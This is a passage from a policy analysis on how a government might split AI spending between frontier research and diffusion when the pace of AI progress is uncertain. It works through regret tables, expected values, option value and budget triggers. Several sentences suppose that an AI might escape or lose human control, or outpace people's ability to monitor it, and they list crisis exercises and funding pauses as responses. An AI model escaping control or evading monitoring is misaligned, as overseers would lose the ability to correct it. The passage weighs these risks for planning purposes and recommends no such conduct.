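An invented example shows how to compare budgets when the path is unknown. Suppose a government can spend the same amount in three ways, and the numbers measure the benefit to the country.

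| Budget | Rapid path | Gradual path | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-heavy | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Diffusion-heavy | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| Mixed | 75 | 60 | 25 |

Regret is the difference between what a budget earns on a path and what the best budget for that path would have earned. The mixed budget earns 75 on the rapid path, where the best budget earns 100, so its regret there is 25. On the gradual path its regret is 10. Its largest regret is therefore 25, the lowest maximum of the three budgets, though the frontier-heavy budget's is only slightly higher at 30.

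A government that is willing to put a probability p on the rapid path can also compare average results:

frontier-heavy = 40 + 60p

diffusion-heavy = 70 − 50p

mixed = 60 + 15p

The mixed budget has the highest average when p is between about 15% and 44%. At 30%, it averages 64.5, compared with 58 for the frontier-heavy budget and 55 for the diffusion-heavy one.

These results depend on the assumption that the mixed budget earns 75 on the rapid path. If a partial effort at the frontier is too little to compete, it might earn only 30. Its average would then be 60 − 30p, which is never the highest, so the government should choose the diffusion-heavy budget if p is below about 27% and the frontier-heavy budget if p is higher. The mixed budget's largest regret would also rise to 70.

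With these numbers, the mixed budget must earn more than about 47 on the rapid path to have the highest average at some probability, and more than 70 to have the smallest regret. If returns were proportional to spending, an even split would earn 60 on the rapid path and 55 on the gradual one, and would never beat the better of the two extremes on average. Hedging raises the average only when the first part of the money achieves more than the last.

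The value of partial funding depends on what the money buys. With half the funding, a testing institute can still test half as many models, and a security programme can still protect the most important laboratories. But a frontier training run with half the funding produces a weaker model, which may have few users if a better one is available. Partial funding also keeps more of its value when copying is easy, because a country with good researchers and a moderate number of chips can then follow the leader within months.

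A mixed budget is therefore safer for the United States than for most other countries. Private firms already pay for most of the American frontier effort, so modest public spending on power, security and testing adds to work that is already competitive. A country that has to build its own frontier laboratory could easily end up with the 30 instead of the 75. It would probably do better to join a leading project or spend on diffusion and guaranteed access.

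Averaging also counts a disaster like any other loss. Suppose frontier-heavy spending on the rapid path risks losing control of the AI, an outcome worth 0, and the mixed budget carries no such risk. If the risk is above 25%, the frontier-heavy budget averages less than 75 on the rapid path, so the mixed budget is better on both paths.

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible at all, rather than be folded into an average, because leaders owe it to everyone, not only their own citizens, to prevent grave harm. Governments can then choose among the remaining strategies according to national interests. A finance ministry could apply this by excluding any programme whose risk of disaster exceeded a stated limit, then comparing the benefits of the rest. However, nobody can yet measure the risk well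 enough to say which programmes exceed the limit.

### Paying to keep a choice open

A government can start with one budget and change it when it learns more. The extra benefit it expects from being able to change it is called option value.

Suppose the rapid path has a 30% chance. The government begins with the diffusion-heavy budget and spends 3 on keeping sites, staff and power connections ready. If it sees a clear signal of rapid progress, it switches to the frontier. Because it starts late, it earns 80 instead of 100. Its average result is

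0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 − 3 = 70

which is better than the mixed budget's 64.5. But the advantage disappears if a late switch earns less than about 62, or if the government misses the signal too often. If it missed half of all rapid paths and earned only 20 on those, its average would fall to 61. Waiting for a signal is best when the signal is reliable and arrives early enough to act on.

A government can improve its chances by paying for the slow parts of a project first. In Poland, a data centre takes four years to build, and about half of that is spent waiting for official decisions. Suppose a €10 billion data centre needs €500 million and two years for land, permits and a power connection, then €9.5 billion and another two years for the building and chips. If the government pays for the first part now, it halves the time it will need after a signal. If the signal never comes, it risks 5%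 of the full cost, though it might recover some of that by selling the site or using it for ordinary computing.

The same reasoning applies to security checks on staff and to hardware that could verify an agreement with a rival. Spending on the chips themselves should come last.

Contracts can also preserve flexibility, for example by including a right to cancel or by releasing each payment only after an independent test. Suppliers charge more for such terms because they take on more risk. A right to cancel halfway might add 10% to the price of a €1 billion project. The government would then pay €1.1 billion if the project runs to the end and €550 million if it cancels, which is cheaper on average than a fixed €1 billion contract if the chance of cancelling is above about 18%.

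Saving money can also limit a government's later choices. If a country shuts down its best AI research group because progress looks gradual, the researchers may move abroad, and rebuilding the group could take a decade. Keeping a small group funded may be worth the expense even if its results are modest, because its members can judge foreign advances and help copy them.

### Strategies that suit either path

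Some analysts look for national goals that would make sense however AI develops. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies for the United States. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote and that may contain errors, the six are:

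- Keep the lead in AI technology, and use it responsibly.
- Spread AI through the American economy faster.
- Make the United States the centre of the world's AI networks.
- Ensure that AI is safe at home.
- Share the benefits widely among Americans.
- Share them with the rest of the world.

Only the first goal depends mainly on frontier spending. The others involve diffusion, safety or the distribution of gains, and a country would need some of each on either path. The list is more useful for finding neglected goals than for setting a budget, because it does not show how much money to move from one goal to another.

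RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on the five races that Kahl and Mitre identified: to develop AGI, to adopt AI in the economy, to adopt it in the armed forces and intelligence services, to shape the global AI ecosystem, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson argues that good risk management could help a country in all five, and that governments should aim for the largest net benefit after subtracting the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption.

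Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because firms are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies that already used AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. He imagines four futures, ranging from occasional small accidents to damage that far exceeds AI's benefits. In the worse ones, accidents spread between countries, so even a country that uses little AI suffers.

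Better risk management could let a follower overtake the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and causes damage of 90, for a net gain of 10. The follower gets the same AI two years later but suffers 5% less damage, so it gains 14.5 a year. The follower's total gain passes the leader's a little under six and a half years after the leader began. If the leader's damage were 103, the leader would lose 3 a year while the follower gained about 2.

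This result depends on gradual progress. If both countries' net gains doubled every year, the follower would never catch up, because its yearly gain would always be about 36% of the leader's. Resilience is still valuable on the rapid path because it protects a country from disaster, but it would not by itself win the race.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) makes resilience the central goal of policy because experts disagree so strongly about how fast AI will progress.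 It rejects a wait-and-see approach because waiting leaves society no better able to withstand a shock.

Resilience can conflict with other plans for stability. Hendrycks and colleagues would deliberately leave data centres vulnerable so that no country could race to superintelligence without fear of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller would make the same industry harder to disrupt. A government cannot fully do both, so it would have to decide whether it is more afraid of losing its own AI or of a rival completing a dangerous project.

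### Low-regret measures

A low-regret measure is one that a government would be glad to have funded on either path, or that would cost little if it proved unnecessary. Fist, Khan and colleagues chose their 23 recommendations for American AI policy on this basis. For example, they propose spending $84 million a year on testing at CAISI. Ten years of this would cost $840 million, which would be worth paying for a 10% chance of preventing $8.4 billion in damage.

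Their proposals to develop verification technology and set risk thresholds in advance are also inexpensive, so they count as low-regret even though they mainly help on the rapid path. The table gives examples of measures with substantial uses on both paths.

| Measure | Use on the rapid path | Use on the gradual path | Possible waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model testing | Warns of dangerous skills | Shows which products are reliable | Tests for skills that never appear |
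| Security at AI laboratories | Makes frontier models harder to steal | Protects commercial secrets | Protection for models that rivals soon match anyway |
| Software updates at hospitals and utilities | Reduces harm from stronger attacks | Reduces harm from ordinary attacks | Very little |
| Permits and power connections | Speed up large training sites | Serve smaller data centres and other industries | Power lines to unused sites |
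| Public datasets | Help to train each new model | Help firms adapt existing models | Data that nobody uses |
| Crisis exercises | Prepare officials for loss of control | Prepare them for outages and misuse | Some of the officials' time |

Kahl and Mitre recommend exercises in which officials practise responding to catastrophic misuse of AI or to an AI that has escaped control. An exercise can also reveal problems that are cheap to fix, such as two agencies that each expect the other to order a data centre to shut down.

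Agencies can label anything they already wanted "low-regret". A power line that costs billions is a poor hedge if no factory, town or data centre is likely to use it. Before accepting the label, a treasury can ask what else the money would have bought on each path. A measure that costs $1 billion and would return $2 billion on the rapid path but only $200 million on the gradual one is a bet on rapid progress, because it loses money on average unless the rapid path has a probability above about 44%.

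### Indicators that should move money

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier advances, how fast others replicate those advances, and how Chinese investment shifts. The Atlantic Council calls for a national AI scorecard. The table lists measures that such a scorecard could include.

| Indicator | Change that favours frontier spending | Change that favours diffusion spending |
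|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises above the roughly 15% that self-sustaining acceleration requires | Stays well below 15% and stops rising |
| Pace of progress after allowing for extra compute | Keeps increasing | Levels off |
| AI systems that improve their successors | Each version is better at making the next improvement | Improvements are one-off |
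| Catch-up time on private tests | Lengthens | Stays short or shrinks |
| Extra price that users pay for the best model | Rises | Falls as cheap models become good enough |
| Results in firms that use AI | Improve without public help | Stay flat while use spreads |
| China's spending on training and chips | Rises sharply | Moves towards applications |

The first two indicators matter most for telling the paths apart, and outsiders know least about them. The 9% estimate of the productivity gain relies on engineers' own reports. To measure the gain properly, evaluators would need regular access to laboratories' data on their staff, compute and unreleased models. Paying for that access is therefore one of the cheapest ways for a government to improve its other spending decisions.

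A government should read catch-up time together with the pace of progress, since the same lag means a larger gap when progress is faster.

A government should rarely decide how to divide its budget on the basis of a single indicator. Suppose it puts the chance of the rapid path at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It then sees a change that is three times as likely on the rapid path as on the gradual one. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. In the payoff example, the mixed budget would still be best, though barely. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the frontier-heavy budget would be best.

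The second signal must be independent of the first. METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic and the productivity estimates from Anthropic's staff both concern one company, so they should count for less than similar evidence from two companies. Similar results at Google or a Chinese developer would be more persuasive.

It helps to decide in advance how the money would move. The table shows an invented budget of $10 billion a year.

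| Item ($ billion) | Starting budget | After signals of rapid progress | After signals of gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier research and compute | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Diffusion | 4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Testing, security and safety | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reserve | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If signals of rapid progress appear, the government can immediately use the reserve to rent chips and pay for emergency security, before cutting other spending. Diffusion funding would then fall gradually as existing grants ended, so that a hospital, for example, would not have to abandon a half-finished project. Safety spending would rise along with frontier spending because rapid progress makes a lead more valuable and loss of control more likely. If evaluators reported that people could no longer monitor the newest models, the government should stop the extra frontier funding until people could monitor them again.

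If signs pointed to gradual progress, the government would let some compute contracts expire and hire more advisers for small firms. It would keep funding enough frontier research to notice if the trend changed again.

Constant switching would waste money, so the rules should require a signal to last, perhaps through two consecutive six-monthly reviews. The government could also use different thresholds in each direction. For example, it might shift spending towards the frontier when the probability of the rapid path rose above 50%, but shift it back only when the probability fell below 35%. Movements between 40% and 48% would then not trigger a change.

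### Nobody agrees on the probabilities

Officials can sometimes agree on a budget even when they disagree about how likely the rapid path is. This partly answers the objection that the 20% in the example is invented and that experts' estimates are too far apart to be useful. Someone who gives the rapid path a 20% chance and someone who gives it 40% would both choose the mixed budget. But a sceptic at 5% and an enthusiast at 70% would disagree about the budget, and no calculation can settle that disagreement.

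Choosing the budget whose largest regret is smallest avoids the need for probabilities, but adding a new option can change how the existing budgets rank. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that would earn 130 on the rapid path and 0 on the gradual one. The best possible result on the rapid path is now 130, so the mixed budget's largest regret rises to 55, while the frontier-heavy budget's stays at 30. The frontier-heavy budget now ranks first, although neither budget has changed. This means that anyone who can add an extreme option to the list can influence the result.

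The payoffs are as uncertain as the probabilities, but a government can still use the method to find out which assumptions affect its choice. If lowering the mixed budget's payoff from 75 to 65 does not change the choice but lowering it to 45 does, officials can concentrate on whether a partial effort would do that badly.

### Preparing for a race can start one

A more serious objection is that a government's choice affects which scenario it ends up in. If the United States increases frontier spending because China might race, China may race in response. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China is not truly a race and is not worth running. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger warns that expectations about the future can make countries unpredictable, since each may act on a mistaken fear of what the other is about to achieve.

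Suppose, in the payoff example, that frontier-heavy spending provokes a rival to match it, which cuts the benefit on the rapid path from 100 to 60. The average benefit of frontier-heavy spending becomes 40 + 20p, which is lower than the mixed budget's average at every probability. This strengthens the case for a mixed budget, provided that the mixed budget does not also provoke the rival.

Restraint by one country does not guarantee restraint by its rival. Sullivan and Feldman point out that China could race in secret, and that its decision depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the two countries' choices and finds that the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.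 A shared danger may therefore restrain both countries more than a smaller budget in one of them would.

A government can reduce the danger by favouring measures that threaten other countries less, which are the better hedge when the protection is similar. Software updates for hospitals threaten nobody, and research on verification could help a rival as well. A secret programme to build superintelligence would look like preparation for dominance, whatever its stated purpose.

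### Governments change course slowly

Shifting money after a signal works only if the government can act in time. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Sullivan said that Congress tends to act on complex subjects only after real-world harm, such as a terrorist attack or job losses in important industries. If a signal comes a year before the opportunity closes but a new budget takes 18 months, the option to switch has no value.

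Legislators could shorten the delay by voting on the rules before the signal arrives. They could create the reserve now, name the indicators that would trigger its release, and let a designated official spend it without a new vote. Unemployment benefits work in a similar way in many countries, where spending rises automatically when people lose their jobs in a recession. These powers should expire unless legislators renew them, so that an emergency programme does not become permanent.

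Under automatic rules, a laboratory that would receive more money when AI research speeds up has a reason to manipulate the indicators to show a speedup. The measurements should therefore come from evaluators whom the laboratories do not pay, and some of the tests should be private. Officials also need the power to override a trigger if an indicator has obviously failed, but they should have to explain publicly why they did so.

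Some governments will still be slow to redirect money even with these rules. In the earlier example, starting with diffusion and switching later beat the mixed budget only if a late switch earned more than about 62. A government that usually needs two years to redirect money should assume its switch would earn less. It would do better to adopt a mixed budget from the start and fund early whatever takes longest to build.
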